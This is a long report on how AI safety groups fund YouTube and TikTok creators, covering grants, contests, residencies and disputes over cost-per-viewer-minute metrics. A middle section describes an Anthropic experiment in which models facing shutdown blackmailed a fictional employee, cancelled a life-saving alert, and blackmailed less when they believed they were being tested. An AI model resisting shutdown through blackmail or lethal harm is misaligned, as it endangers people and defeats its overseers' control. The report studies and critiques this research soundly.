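ControlAI pays for individual videos on established channels. Other AI safety funders support many smaller creators, hoping that a few will build large audiences and keep talking about AI after the funding ends. Some fund specific projects, while others bring creators to the San Francisco Bay Area for weeks of training.

### Grants for particular projects

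The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened its Digital Media Accelerator in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the program had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and that its application form gave a planned budget of $100,000 a month. At that rate, a year's budget would be $1.2 million, or an average of $40,000 for each of 30 projects. That average is less than half the cost of one Rational Animations video, but a presenter with a camera needs much less money than an animation studio.

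The Future of Life Institute says on its *Digital Media Accelerator* page that it looks for creators who have a following or a strong idea, especially those who would regularly cover AI safety. Its examples include a TikTok account with daily AI news and a short series about jobs on an existing education channel. Recipients must disclose the funding in a way that suits the platform.

FLI influences the content mainly by choosing whom to fund. It describes AI companies as "recklessly racing" to build systems they cannot control, so a creator who thinks the danger is overblown has little reason to apply. In September 2026 it listed three priority topics: the industry's "race-to-replace" people, harms and incidents involving advanced AI, and the possible loss of control. Applicants were then waiting longer than usual for a decision. Outside the accelerator, FLI's *AI Narrative Project* (2026)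 announced a $250,000 grant to get storytellers to cover AI safety in the mass media.

Manifund is a website where people raise money for charitable projects. Some of its donors are "regrantors", who choose which projects to fund with other people's money. Two regrantors gave $100,000 for a feature film about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose their influence bit by bit as AI takes over what they do. Gavin Leech, who gave $97,000 of it, praised the filmmakers' AI-assisted work as more than ten times cheaper than traditional production. Kurzgesagt, by contrast, promises that its videos will stay human-made.

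Creators can also propose a series of projects on Manifund. Michaël Trazzi has listed 52 explainers and podcasts, a documentary about the Californian AI safety bill SB 1047, a TikTok channel meant to reach ten million people, and a video on a hunger strike over Google DeepMind. Another proposal on Manifund was to have more than 100 small creators make 250 to 300 videos about the same research and compare which framings, metaphors and levels of detail worked on each platform. This would be valuable because most creators learn what works from their own videos, which differ in too many ways to show why one did better than another.

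### A prize for "Writing Doom"

In a contest, creators finish the work first and the funder pays only the winners. Suzy Shepherd's "Writing Doom" (2024) won a $20,000 grand prize from FLI and later passed 500,000 views on YouTube. The 27-minute film is about television writers who have to make a superintelligence the villain of their next season. As they argue over whether the plot is believable, their dialogue covers the case for AI risk and the usual objections to it.

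One admirer guessed that she had spent less than $20,000 in cash. If so, the prize covered her expenses but perhaps not her time. A contest's funder doesn't pay for the losing films, but the entrants who made them do, so contests suit people who have savings or would have made the film anyway.

For a later contest, the Future of Life Institute offered more than $100,000 in prizes for creative media based on *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by FLI's Anthony Aguirre. Entrants could submit videos, games, writing or workshops by the end of November 2025. Aguirre and his colleagues were to judge entries partly on how well they engaged with his essay, which gave entrants a reason not to argue with it.

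### Two residencies for creators

In 2025 Mox, a shared workspace in San Francisco, proposed a three-month fellowship for twenty paid creators, aiming to find "America's Next Top AI Safety Communicator". The programme that followed, the Frame Fellowship, started smaller. Akshyae Singh founded it with Austin Chen, the other regrantor behind the disempowerment film, and describes the first cohort in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*. *Meet the Fellows* is the source for details of the second cohort, and Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* is the source for details of the rival bootcamp of the same name.

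| | Frame, first cohort | Frame, second cohort | Plz Don't Kill Us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January to March 2026 | 7 September to 15 November 2026 | July 2026 |
| Length | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 month |
| Creators | 11, from over 150 applicants | 14, from hundreds of applicants | Nearly 60 |
| What they post | At least 60% about AI's effects on society | Mostly AI safety, in one of two tracks | One short video a day, on any subject |

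Singh calls the first cohort a success. The fellows made more than 260 pieces of content, about three per person per week, which drew an estimated 7 million views. That averages roughly 27,000 views per piece, although one or two hits may account for much of the total. Some of the views may also have gone to content unrelated to AI, since the rule let fellows make up to 40 percent of their content about other subjects.

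After the programme, 60 percent of the fellows received funding, contracts or partnerships from organisations such as FLI, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. AI safety groups evidently want trained creators, but this figure does not show whether the public wants them too. ControlAI was already a partner of the fellowship, so its later support was not an independent endorsement.

Singh also reports that the fellows found eight weeks too short, the mentors mostly gave only one-off sessions, and reimbursements took much longer than planned. The call for applications, *The Frame Fellowship*, promised flights, housing and a stipend, yet one accepted fellow asked donors on Manifund to cover travel, accommodation and basic living costs. Fellows may have had to pay first and wait for reimbursement, which would exclude people without savings.

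The second cohort is more experienced. It includes a former CNBC correspondent, a two-time winner at the Cannes Lions advertising festival, and the founder of a media company with more than a million subscribers. Six of the 14 fellows will work with an existing organisation, including one who will help MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, attract more applicants. Frame therefore now also supplies AI safety groups with communications staff, although it still backs independent channels.

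Plz Don't Kill Us was much looser. The writer and sex researcher Aella ran it with Ronny Fernandez at Lighthaven, a converted hotel in Berkeley where the rationality community meets. Creators lived there rent-free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. Anyone who missed the midnight deadline had to leave.

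Winsome Marketing's blog post *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency* reports that the organisers aimed to raise $800,000 and had about 60 percent of it before the bootcamp, from MIRI, which Yudkowsky founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker. If they reached their goal, they had about $13,000 per creator. Creators got a $2,000 stipend, according to Gazetteer SF's *Aella wants to know how you’d defile a cow*.

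Transformer found that most of them did not go viral. The bootcamp's most popular AI video was a TikTok by Avisha NessAiver, an experienced science communicator, which drew more than 6 million views. It defended the industry against false claims about how much water data centres use. The most-watched video on the programme's own feed was a sketch about a loyal best friend.

One of the organisers, a MIRI employee who goes by keltan, said the aim was to get more views per dollar than advertising would. The organisers had not yet done a full review when Transformer's article appeared, but were already inviting applications for the next round.

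### Steering creators or leaving them alone

Frame and Plz Don't Kill Us disagree about how far to push creators towards AI. Singh thinks the field needs more of "the SAME" content from different people, because viewers trust narrators they can relate to, and most people in AI safety are white men in the Bay Area. Janet Oganah, a Frame fellow who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, is an example that supports his case. About 70 percent of her audience are women, many of them from the African diaspora, and she covers AI mainly through its effects on work. Frame's broad 60 percent rule let her do that without having to cover extinction.

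The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us repeatedly told creators that they did not have to mention AI. "And we're like, no, no, do silly things!" said keltan. Fernandez thinks such a programme will accidentally become an "indoctrination camp" unless the people running it work hard to avoid that. The organisers also took this approach because they hoped some of the creators would eventually become famous. "If we ever need to call on them, then we can," keltan said.

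Followers could find either approach inauthentic. Someone who subscribed for book reviews may suspect that money is the reason when the reviewer suddenly starts talking about rogue AI. Tyler Alterman, who took part in Plz Don't Kill Us, similarly thought the singer Ariana Grande would alienate many of her fans if she took up the cause. But a creator who spends years making jokes and is then called on for a campaign could seem more deceptive, because followers never knew about the plan, whereas the subject of a Frame video about AI is obvious.

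Leaving creators alone did not produce much disagreement either. Fernandez said he would encourage videos that argued against taking existential risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the bootcamp's videos and never saw one. Many of the videos were not about AI, which makes this weaker evidence of conformity, but Fernandez himself saw the pressure to agree with the people in charge. He and Aella had also made nearly all the admissions decisions, and their application form included a deliberately obscene question to put off anyone their humour would upset. Choosing people who shared their humour may also have favoured people inclined to share their opinions.

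Outsiders were suspicious before the bootcamp began. Gazetteer SF found commenters asking what the catch was. The investor Marc Andreessen shared the application link and called the "inner party of AI doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift", though he did not say this of the bootcamp itself. His own firm had just finished an eight-week bootcamp for content creators. One participant in Plz Don't Kill Us, Camden, accepted that the programme fitted the technical definition of a manufactured grassroots movement. Another, Wyn, replied that artists have always needed resources and succeed only if people connect with them. That defence works better for a singer than for somebody who tells people what to fear, because people can enjoy a song without knowing who funded it, but knowing who paid for a warning helps them decide how far to trust it. FLI's disclosure rule addresses this problem directly,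 whichever approach a programme takes.

CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the creators, worried that people would take the programme for a "psyop" and that it lacked a moral argument. The organisers avoided political messages, such as telling the left that billionaires are evil or the right that AI weakens traditional families. CJ expected a programme without a moral argument to reach only people who already agreed with its founders, and advised them to give up control of the narrative. That would mean paying for videos whose arguments the funders might consider wrong.

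### Species and the blackmail experiment

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, was one of Frame's mentors. At an event marking the end of the first cohort, he told the fellows about one of his videos that flopped at first, then reached 10 million views after he changed its title. The video covers a June 2025 Anthropic study of what AI models do when someone threatens to shut them down.

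Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. In the main scenario, each model worked for a fictional firm and had a bland goal, such as promoting global cooperation. It could learn from the firm's emails that an employee called Kyle Johnson was having an affair and would shut the model down at 5 p.m. Nobody told the model to use this information, but many models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of the models.

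| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Spartz also reports that the blackmail rate fell to 37 percent when the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage. In a separate version that Spartz describes, the model blackmailed the employee in 55 percent of the runs in which it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it thought the situation was a test.

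The "murder" comes from a more extreme scenario, in which the person about to shut the model down is trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen. An automatic alert has gone to the emergency services, and the model can cancel it. Most models cancelled the alert, according to Simon Willison, a software developer who called the scenario "particularly contrived". Anthropic called it "extremely contrived" and considered it even less likely than the blackmail scenario.

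*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* argues that researchers have to try unusual situations to find out which ones lead to dangerous behaviour, and how often. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, was impressed that the same prompts worked unchanged on other companies' models, so the behaviour is probably not a quirk of one model. But the 96 percent rate applies only to this scenario, and is not the chance that an AI with access to an ordinary inbox will blackmail someone.

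Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic later attributed the blackmail mainly to a gap in Claude 4's safety training (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools such as email. They think the model took the prompt for the start of a dramatic story and behaved like the AIs in the science fiction it had learned from. When they trained a model on the principles Anthropic sets for Claude and on stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. This explanation makes it less likely that the models had a settled wish to survive, but an AI that plays the villain while connected to a real email account could still do harm.

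Newer models do better on the test. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any scenario. However, Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios, so its perfect score is weak evidence that it behaves well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and also almost never blackmailed, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

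### Whether "murder" was fair

Social Discovery's *Species* lists the video as "It Begins: An AI Literally Attempted Murder To Avoid Shutdown". Spartz's reference list, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*, still has the earlier title. The list also places the murder claim 16 seconds into the video, so he seems to have retitled the video after a claim it already contained. The earlier title was not accurate either, because the AI blackmailed an invented employee, not a real researcher.

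There is a case for "attempted murder". The models cancelled a call for help that a man needed to survive, and by Spartz's account their written reasoning showed that they understood this. The victim did not exist, but in many legal systems a person who shoots at a dummy, believing it is human, can still be guilty of an attempt. The label therefore depends on whether the models believed the situation was real. If they treated it as a story, "literally" is wrong. Nobody can yet settle which it was, so "literally" is an overstatement of what the experiment showed. The title's biggest fault is that it leaves out that this was a test, so someone scrolling past would assume that a real person had nearly died.

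People who watch the video learn more. The narrator explains within the first minute that Anthropic had set up an experiment, and Spartz gives a source for nearly every claim. But he also calls the prompts "totally neutral", according to *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, Cockatoo's transcript of the streamer Asmongold watching the video. They were neutral in that nobody suggested blackmail, but the researchers had put a shutdown, a deadline and a compromising secret in the same inbox, which is a strong hint. Asmongold responded to the opening by saying that this was "actually happening now". He was performing for an audience, but other viewers could easily have had the same impression.

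The title also reaches people who never watch the video. If one in ten appearances of the title led to a click, 10 million views would mean that it appeared about 100 million times, and 90 million of those appearances didn't lead anyone to hear about the experiment. "AIs Let a Man Die in a Test" would have been more accurate and still alarming, though it might have attracted fewer viewers.

It is unclear how much the new title helped, because Spartz compared the video's performance before and after the change, and YouTube sometimes promotes an old video for other reasons. Showing each title to different viewers at the same time, as AI in Context does, would have been a better test. The channel did grow quickly, from about 73,400 subscribers in an August 2025 copy of its page, *Species*, to more than 300,000 by April 2026. That growth gave Frame's fellows good reason to listen to Spartz, but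 they were most likely to learn from him that a more frightening word in the title can make an unsuccessful video succeed.

Spartz has since turned towards stories about how AI might take over, which he says evoke "the most primal caveman emotion". He had made some before, including one about *AI 2027*. He cannot misreport an experiment in fiction, but he titled a May 2026 video "The First 48 Hours of an AI Civil War - A Realistic Scenario", and viewers have no source list they could use to check whether it is realistic.

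## Counting what a dollar of video buys

In September 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch, a Manifund regrantor, published *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, which compares channels by viewing time per dollar. AI safety videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund, and Chen, who later helped start the Frame Fellowship, was considering funding more of them. He wanted to know what donors were getting for the money they gave to video creators. Abramovitch wrote the text and chose most of the numbers that depend on judgement.

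He called it early work on a "GiveWell for AI safety". GiveWell recommends global health charities using calculations that anyone can inspect and change, and Abramovitch complained that AI safety funders rarely publish anything similar. The two men together spent only about a quarter of one full-time job on the project, so they published quickly and asked for corrections in public, and they received many.

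### The formula

Abramovitch measures a video's output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three terms give ordinary viewer-minutes. The other three are weights that he assigns to each channel.

| Weight | What it measures | Meaning of a weight of 1 | Usual range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | How influential, talented or wealthy the viewers are | A person picked at random from the whole world | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
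| Fidelity | How well the video gets an important message across | A minute is worth as much as a minute of an average Robert Miles video on AI safety | 0.01 to 10 |
| Message | How closely the message matches what the funder wants to say | The message the funder most wants people to hear | -1 to 1 |

Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the US president might deserve an audience weight of a billion. The message weight depends on the funder. A funder who mainly wants viewers to move into AI safety careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development, and -1 to one that calls for building AI as fast as possible. Two funders can therefore rank the channels differently using the same viewing figures.

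Because the three weights are multiplied together, errors in them multiply too. If each weight is double what it should be, the result is eight times what it should be. The definitions also overlap, since the importance of the message affects both the fidelity weight and the message weight.

### What creators reported and what Abramovitch guessed

Abramovitch wrote a script that collected the views and length of every video on a channel. He assumed that the average view lasted 33 percent of the video, a figure he took from conversations with creators. When creators sent him their data, he used that instead. The appendix to *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* and his replies to comments show how much the sources varied.

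| Channel | Cost | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | $126,000, reported | Reported |
| Species | $200,000, reported | Reported |
| Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast about AI | $750,000, partly reported | Reported, YouTube only |
| Rational Animations | $4,395,132, reported | Estimated from views |
| Robert Miles | $1 million, guessed | Estimated from views |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $500,000, guessed | Estimated from views |

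The costs include unpaid work, valued at the salary the creator could have earned elsewhere. Otherwise, a channel could look cheap because its owner was living on savings. A year of Drew Spartz's time makes up half of the total for Species. AI in Context's $126,000 also includes staff time, though the channel later put the cost of the same video at about $160,000.

Creators' replies show how far off two of Abramovitch's guesses were. He first assumed that people watched half of each Species video, but Spartz told him 30 to 35 percent was more realistic. For Rational Animations, he added up the grants he could find and allowed about 10 percent for others, which gave roughly $3.5 million. The true total was about a quarter higher. Errors of this size matter little when one channel does ten times better than another, but they could easily reverse the ranking of two channels with similar results.

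### Which channels did well

Abramovitch found that good channels produce about 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. He converts this to 2.5 to 5 hours, but those are weighted hours. For example, if a channel's three weights multiply to 3, then 150 QAVM represent 50 minutes of actual viewing.

Species and Cognitive Revolution, which both earn money from their videos, had the best results, along with well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Abramovitch concluded that long podcasts and very short clips were less cost-effective. But Cognitive Revolution is itself a podcast, and when questioned, he downgraded the conclusion to a "very weak claim" because he had compared so few channels.

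Chen had expected cheap videos to do best. He changed his mind because AI in Context got a strong result from a video that cost more than $100,000, when others spent $10,000 to $20,000.

Rational Animations had the most views but ranked only eighth because of its high spending. It was also eighth in unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar, so the weights don't explain its rank.

### Robert Miles and Rational Animations compared

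Miles's channel shows how much the weights can change a score. Abramovitch estimated that viewers had spent 31.6 million minutes on the channel and that it had cost $1 million, or about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar. He gave it an audience weight of 12, the highest of any channel, after an informal poll in which everybody named Miles first. Its fidelity weight is 1 by definition, since Miles's videos are the standard. With a message weight of 1, the result is 379 QAVM per dollar.

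Rational Animations got an audience weight of 4. Michael Dickens recalculated the ranking in the comments, and his figures imply that the studio produced roughly 30 viewer-minutes per dollar, almost the same as Miles. Both channels have a message weight of 1 in the table, and Rational Animations has a fidelity weight of 0.5, about the highest that Abramovitch gave anyone except Miles.

| Audience weights | Miles, QAVM per dollar | Rational Animations, QAVM per dollar |
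|---|---|---|
| 12 for Miles, 4 for Rational Animations | 379 | 60 |
| 12 for both | 379 | 180 |
| 4 for both | 126 | 60 |

Rational Animations joins the good channels if both audiences get a weight of 12, and Miles drops out of that group if both get 4. Rational Animations doesn't overtake him in either case, because the fidelity weight still counts one minute of his videos as two of theirs. That advantage comes partly from choosing Miles as the standard. A reader of the post suggested using Anthropic's videos instead, which would not have changed the ratio between the two channels but would have made it less natural to assume that everyone else scores below 1.

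Michaël Trazzi, who also makes AI safety videos, objected to giving Miles three times the studio's audience weight. He argued that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and is one of the few who show their face. This is a good objection to using the poll, which measures how well people remember a creator rather than who watches him. But Abramovitch also weighted Miles highly because many of his viewers come from Computerphile and are interested in technical subjects, so they are more likely than most people to be able to do alignment research.

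Miles then corrected the underlying figures. His channel had 46.4 million viewer-minutes, not 31.6 million, and he estimated another 97.3 million for his AI videos on Computerphile. He also thought he had received only about $300,000 in funding, although he got that number from an AI research tool. By his calculation, Abramovitch had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8.

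Part of this disagreement is about what to count as a cost. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include about $100,000 a year for Miles's time, since the cost figures for other creators also included their time. With the $1 million figure, the corrected viewing time gives Miles 46 viewer-minutes per dollar for his own channel, or 144 with Computerphile. If only the $300,000 counts, the results are 155 and 479. The results with Computerphile leave out whatever it spent on making the videos. Even the lowest of the four results is almost 50% higher than the original estimate.

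### Compared with advertising

To show whether 150 QAVM per dollar is a lot, Abramovitch compared the channels with other ways of buying people's attention.

| What the money pays for | Calculation | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people to watch | $6 an hour, roughly the world's average income | 10 |
| Promoting a video on YouTube | $0.03 for 15 seconds, or $0.12 a minute | 8.3 |
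| A Super Bowl advertisement | 120 million people × half a minute ÷ $8 million | 7.5 |

He rounds both kinds of advertising to about 8 minutes per dollar. The good channels' figures are 19 to 38 times higher, but they are weighted and the advertising figure is not. For the Super Bowl he suggests an audience weight of 3, because most viewers are American, which gives 24 QAVM per dollar. Elsewhere he uses average income to suggest that an American viewer might be worth seven times the average person, which would raise the advertisement to about 53 QAVM per dollar.

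Unweighted figures make a fairer comparison. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, a pitch for the programme that became the Frame Fellowship, puts AI safety videos at about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, still about 15 times as many as advertising. On Abramovitch's original figures, Miles and Rational Animations get only about four times as many as advertising. Advertising prices exclude production costs, so the real gap is larger.

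Minutes of viewing also differ in quality. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, said he would be "pretty shocked" if paid ads reached equally good viewers, because people who see an ad haven't chosen to watch it. Chen agreed, but thought ads might work better for reaching people who had never heard of AI safety. Experience so far supports Nanda's view, as both Rational Animations and 80,000 Hours had found advertising disappointing.

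Newspaper articles may compete with video on price. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risk, calculated that its work with traditional media had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar. He based this estimate mostly on circulation figures and admitted that it might be too high. Circulation figures include people who received the newspaper but never read the article.

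### Trazzi's corrections

Trazzi, whose channels ranked poorly, replied with the longest list of errors. Before publication, he had told Abramovitch that the draft lacked important data and had offered to help. Chen answered that waiting for everyone's feedback would have delayed the work too much.

His biggest complaint was about his own short videos on TikTok. Abramovitch had listed them at 18 per dollar, and Trazzi's data gave 389. Trazzi called both figures quality-adjusted, but they appear to be plain viewer-minutes, because he later compared the same 18 with an unweighted figure. The difference has two causes:

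- Trazzi had sent view counts but not viewing time. Abramovitch estimated the time from the average length of the clips, and the result was about a tenth of the true figure.
- Trazzi counted only the four weeks that his grant covered, at $2,000 a week, which makes $8,000. Abramovitch had used $24,000 and now thought it should be $26,000, because Trazzi had been making the videos for 13 weeks.

Abramovitch was right about the cost, since he had counted unpaid work for everyone else, and Trazzi was right about the viewing time. With 4.15 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $26,000, the videos got 160 viewer-minutes per dollar, about nine times the published figure.

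Whether that makes Trazzi's clips a good investment depends on the weights. Abramovitch's weights multiply to about 0.1, which would leave 16 QAVM per dollar. He considered TikTok's audience much less valuable and thought that clips from other people's podcasts did not get a message across well. Trazzi proposed 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for message, which multiply to about 1. That would leave about 160 QAVM per dollar and put his clips among the good channels. He pointed out that 88 percent of his TikTok audience was over 25 and more than half lived in rich countries.

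Trazzi had first proposed a fidelity weight of 0.9. Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok deserved so much, because most people there scroll without paying much attention. Trazzi halved the weight after noticing that Cognitive Revolution had only 0.5. But he also had some evidence that people were paying attention. His most popular clip had 1.4 million views and brought him 11,000 followers, about one for every 127 views. Nanda sided with Trazzi on his long YouTube videos, calling their total weight of 0.2 unreasonably low for a specialist channel whose viewers probably already cared about AI safety.

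Trazzi found another error in the figures for FLI. Abramovitch had listed the institute's podcast with 17 million views, but that was the total for the whole channel. Three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war had about 12 million of those views, and the podcast had about 1 million. Abramovitch replied that he had meant to measure the whole channel and that the result was very uncertain, but Trazzi doubted that the $500,000 used in the calculation could have paid for the films as well. If it paid only for the podcast, FLI got about 2 views per dollar, not 34.

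Trazzi also thought the assumption that people watch 33 percent of a video was too generous for podcasts. The average view of his own most popular podcasts lasted 12 percent of the running time, so podcasts without reported data could have scores nearly three times too high. Abramovitch said he had begun to adjust the percentage for length but stopped once creators started sending real figures, which solve the problem only for the creators who sent them.

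Finally, Trazzi said that some podcasts buy views through advertising, and he suggested checking what share of viewers press "like". A video with 20,000 views and 50 likes has a rate of 0.25 percent, which he considers 20 to 40 times too low for a video that people found without advertising. Abramovitch did not mind bought views, because the money spent on them appears in the costs. This answer is sufficient where he has the real viewing time, but not where he assumed that everybody watched a third of the video. Under that assumption, someone who closes an unwanted advertisement after 15 seconds would count as having watched 20 minutes of an hour-long podcast.

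Abramovitch accepted that he had "undoubtedly" made some mistakes and promised to update the spreadsheet as new data arrived. He added Suzy Shepherd's "Writing Doom" to the unweighted figures two weeks after publication. But in late 2026 *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers* still gave its original results, including the range of 150 to 300.

### Whether minutes are the right thing to count

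Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video, although the longer video would produce more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). A good introduction makes the most important points first, so later minutes should add less. He thought short videos scored poorly because of the choice of measure.

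Abramovitch was unsure about Kaufman's choice, but said he would prefer the long video if 5 or 6 million people watched it. By that standard, the long video needs 1.5 to 1.8 times as many viewer-minutes to be worth more. He therefore accepts that later minutes are worth somewhat less, but thinks the difference is too small to invalidate the calculation. His main argument is that hardly anyone has ever done anything because of a one-minute video.

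Spartz suggested looking at what advertisers pay. His 40-minute video earned about $7 per thousand views and his 10-minute one about $4, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. This supports Kaufman, though two videos are weak evidence, and YouTube seems to show fewer ads per minute in long videos. But Spartz also reported that a view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video, which supports Abramovitch. In his experience, people who make only short clips can hardly get their followers to buy a product, let alone join a protest.

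Dickens ranked the ten channels by views per dollar. He also combined views and viewer-minutes into a score, where a channel that is average on both gets 1.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's TikTok | 217 | 0.85 |
| AI in Context | 36 | 1.55 |
| Species | 35 | 1.52 |
| FLI | 35 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 1.02 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 0.46 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 0.21 |
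| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 7 | 0.27 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 0.16 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 0.06 |

Dickens used the original data, so the combined scores for Miles and for Trazzi's TikTok are too low. AI in Context and Species score well on both measures, and Rational Animations and Doom Debates score badly on both. How short videos rank depends almost entirely on whether one counts people or minutes.

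Other critics wanted to count results instead. One compared measuring QAVM to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases it prevents. On this view, viewing time is valuable only if it leads to something else, such as a donation, a career change or a letter to a politician. Trazzi's example was the Siliconversations video that got viewers to email their representatives. He later proposed multiplying a video's views by the share of viewers who do what it asks.

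That would suit ControlAI, which wants letters, but it would be hard to apply to a video that makes no request of viewers or whose effects take years. Abramovitch says people often spend one to three years with a set of ideas before they change career. A count of clicks in the first week would miss most of that effect. Trazzi admitted that comparing creators this way would require all of them to include a request and track the response. Until they do, viewing time has an advantage because YouTube already records it.

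### The next dollar

Abramovitch's figures are averages, a channel's total viewing divided by its total cost. A donor needs to know the marginal figure, meaning how much extra viewing the next dollar would buy, which can be very different. AI in Context had only one major video when he evaluated it, and Chana Messinger warned him to expect the next one to do less well. That next video cost almost four times as much per hour of viewing.

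A channel may also be much better than its average suggests. The host of Doom Debates, which came last in all of Dickens's rankings, complained that new projects spend heavily at the start and find their audience later. Abramovitch refused to include expected growth because every creator would claim to be about to grow. Leaving it out keeps the comparison fair but favours established channels, whose old videos keep getting views at no further cost.

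The difference between average and marginal cost matters most for channels that earn money. Abramovitch subtracts a channel's revenue from its costs. Cognitive Revolution cost about $750,000 over two years and earned about $500,000, so its viewing time is divided by only $250,000, which triples its result. If it had earned $700,000, the same viewing time would have given a result fifteen times as high as without the subtraction. If it had earned $750,000, there would have been no result, because the viewing time would be divided by zero.

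Subtracting revenue makes sense because a channel that supports itself reaches people without using up donations. But such a channel is not necessarily the best place for a donation. If advertisers already pay for every episode, a donor's money may produce no additional viewing. A less efficient channel that would otherwise close could make better use of it.

The averages also leave out failures. Jamie Harris pointed out in a comment on the post that judging video as a whole would require counting the projects that collapsed or never found an audience. Another commenter calculated that "Writing Doom" had produced 228 viewer-minutes per dollar of prize money, assuming people watched a third of the film, but someone who pays for ten films in advance will probably also pay for several that nobody watches. Mox used its figure of 120 viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for training new creators,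 although the figure came from channels that had already survived.

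## Did the videos bring technical researchers into AI safety?

Abramovitch gave Robert Miles's channel the highest audience weight partly because three people told him they worked in AI safety thanks to its videos. A funder interested in field-building may value three such people more than millions of viewer-minutes. A strict test of the videos' effect would count only the people who now do technical work on AI safety and would be doing something else if they had never seen a video.

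Most people who enter AI safety first hear of the problem, then come to believe it is serious, and later retrain or change jobs. A video can cause one of these steps without the others. Someone may first hear of AI risk from Kurzgesagt, find the argument weak, and change their mind two years later after reading a technical paper. Another viewer may already be worried and learn from a video only that the field has jobs. Surveys usually measure one of these steps, so evidence that a video informed or persuaded viewers doesn't show that any of them changed careers.

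### What Robert Miles's viewers did

For *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch spent three days asking roughly 50 people some version of "who is your favourite AI safety creator" or which AI safety YouTubers they watched. He met about 46 of them at Mox, the San Francisco workspace, or at a social event called Taco Tuesday. He messaged the other four, who all worked in AI safety. Everybody named Miles first. Cognitive Revolution and AI in Context came next, though people often remembered AI in Context's presenter only as "Aric".

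As Trazzi pointed out, the question favoured Miles because he was the earliest AI safety YouTuber. It also left out videos that people do not think of as AI safety videos. Nobody mentioned Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers AI, and when Abramovitch brought him up, people did not consider him an AI safety YouTuber. The poll could therefore have missed someone whose career changed because of one of his interviews.

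The three people who credited Miles with their careers are better evidence. Abramovitch wrote in the post that they have careers in AI safety "at least partially due to his videos", but in a later comment that they work in the field because of the videos. The first description would fit someone for whom Miles was one of many influences. Only the second implies that they would not have entered the field without the videos, and people are not very good at judging what they would otherwise have done.

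Three out of 50 is 6 percent, but even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percent. This sample was far from random. Abramovitch says it leans towards San Francisco and AI safety, which would make the share too high for technical people in general. But he asked about favourite creators, not careers, so others who owed their jobs to Miles may not have mentioned it.

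Trazzi also pointed out that if most people in AI safety have watched Miles, it does not follow that many of his viewers go into AI safety. People in the field may have found his channel after they became interested. A funder needs to know how many viewers become researchers because of a channel, and a poll of people at Mox cannot measure that.

An older survey reached more people who had not yet moved into AI safety. AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people get into the field, ran it in early 2021 and shared it as widely as possible. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* summarises what respondents said would help them, what information they lacked and why they were not working on AI safety. In a comment on the analysis, one of the organisers estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from Miles's audience.

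At least 120 people answered the question about what would help them, so half would be about 60 viewers. That half is only a guess, but 60 viewers willing to fill in a careers survey is a good sign for a small channel. Their answers are evidence of interest, which is an intermediate step, and nobody has matched the respondents to what they did next. The organiser also recalled that between 20 and 70 percent of them had asked for help that already existed. If that is roughly right, many interested viewers needed only a link, which a video can easily include.

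Other creators tell similar stories. Drew Spartz says that a large share of people in AI safety cite Miles as their entry point. Trazzi has met people from MATS and AI safety organisations who say they discovered the subject through his podcast, The Inside View. These reports may exaggerate the creators' influence, because people are likely to say something kind when they meet a creator. But the reports come from several sources, and Miles has very likely changed at least a few careers.

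Much of this is probably due to the technically minded viewers who came to him from Computerphile. Abramovitch compares them to the audience that the trading firm Jane Street pays to reach on channels such as Stand-up Maths. These channels get fewer views than many others, but a company that needs mathematicians will pay a lot to reach their viewers. AI safety researchers come from much the same pool.

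### Surveys of people who had already joined

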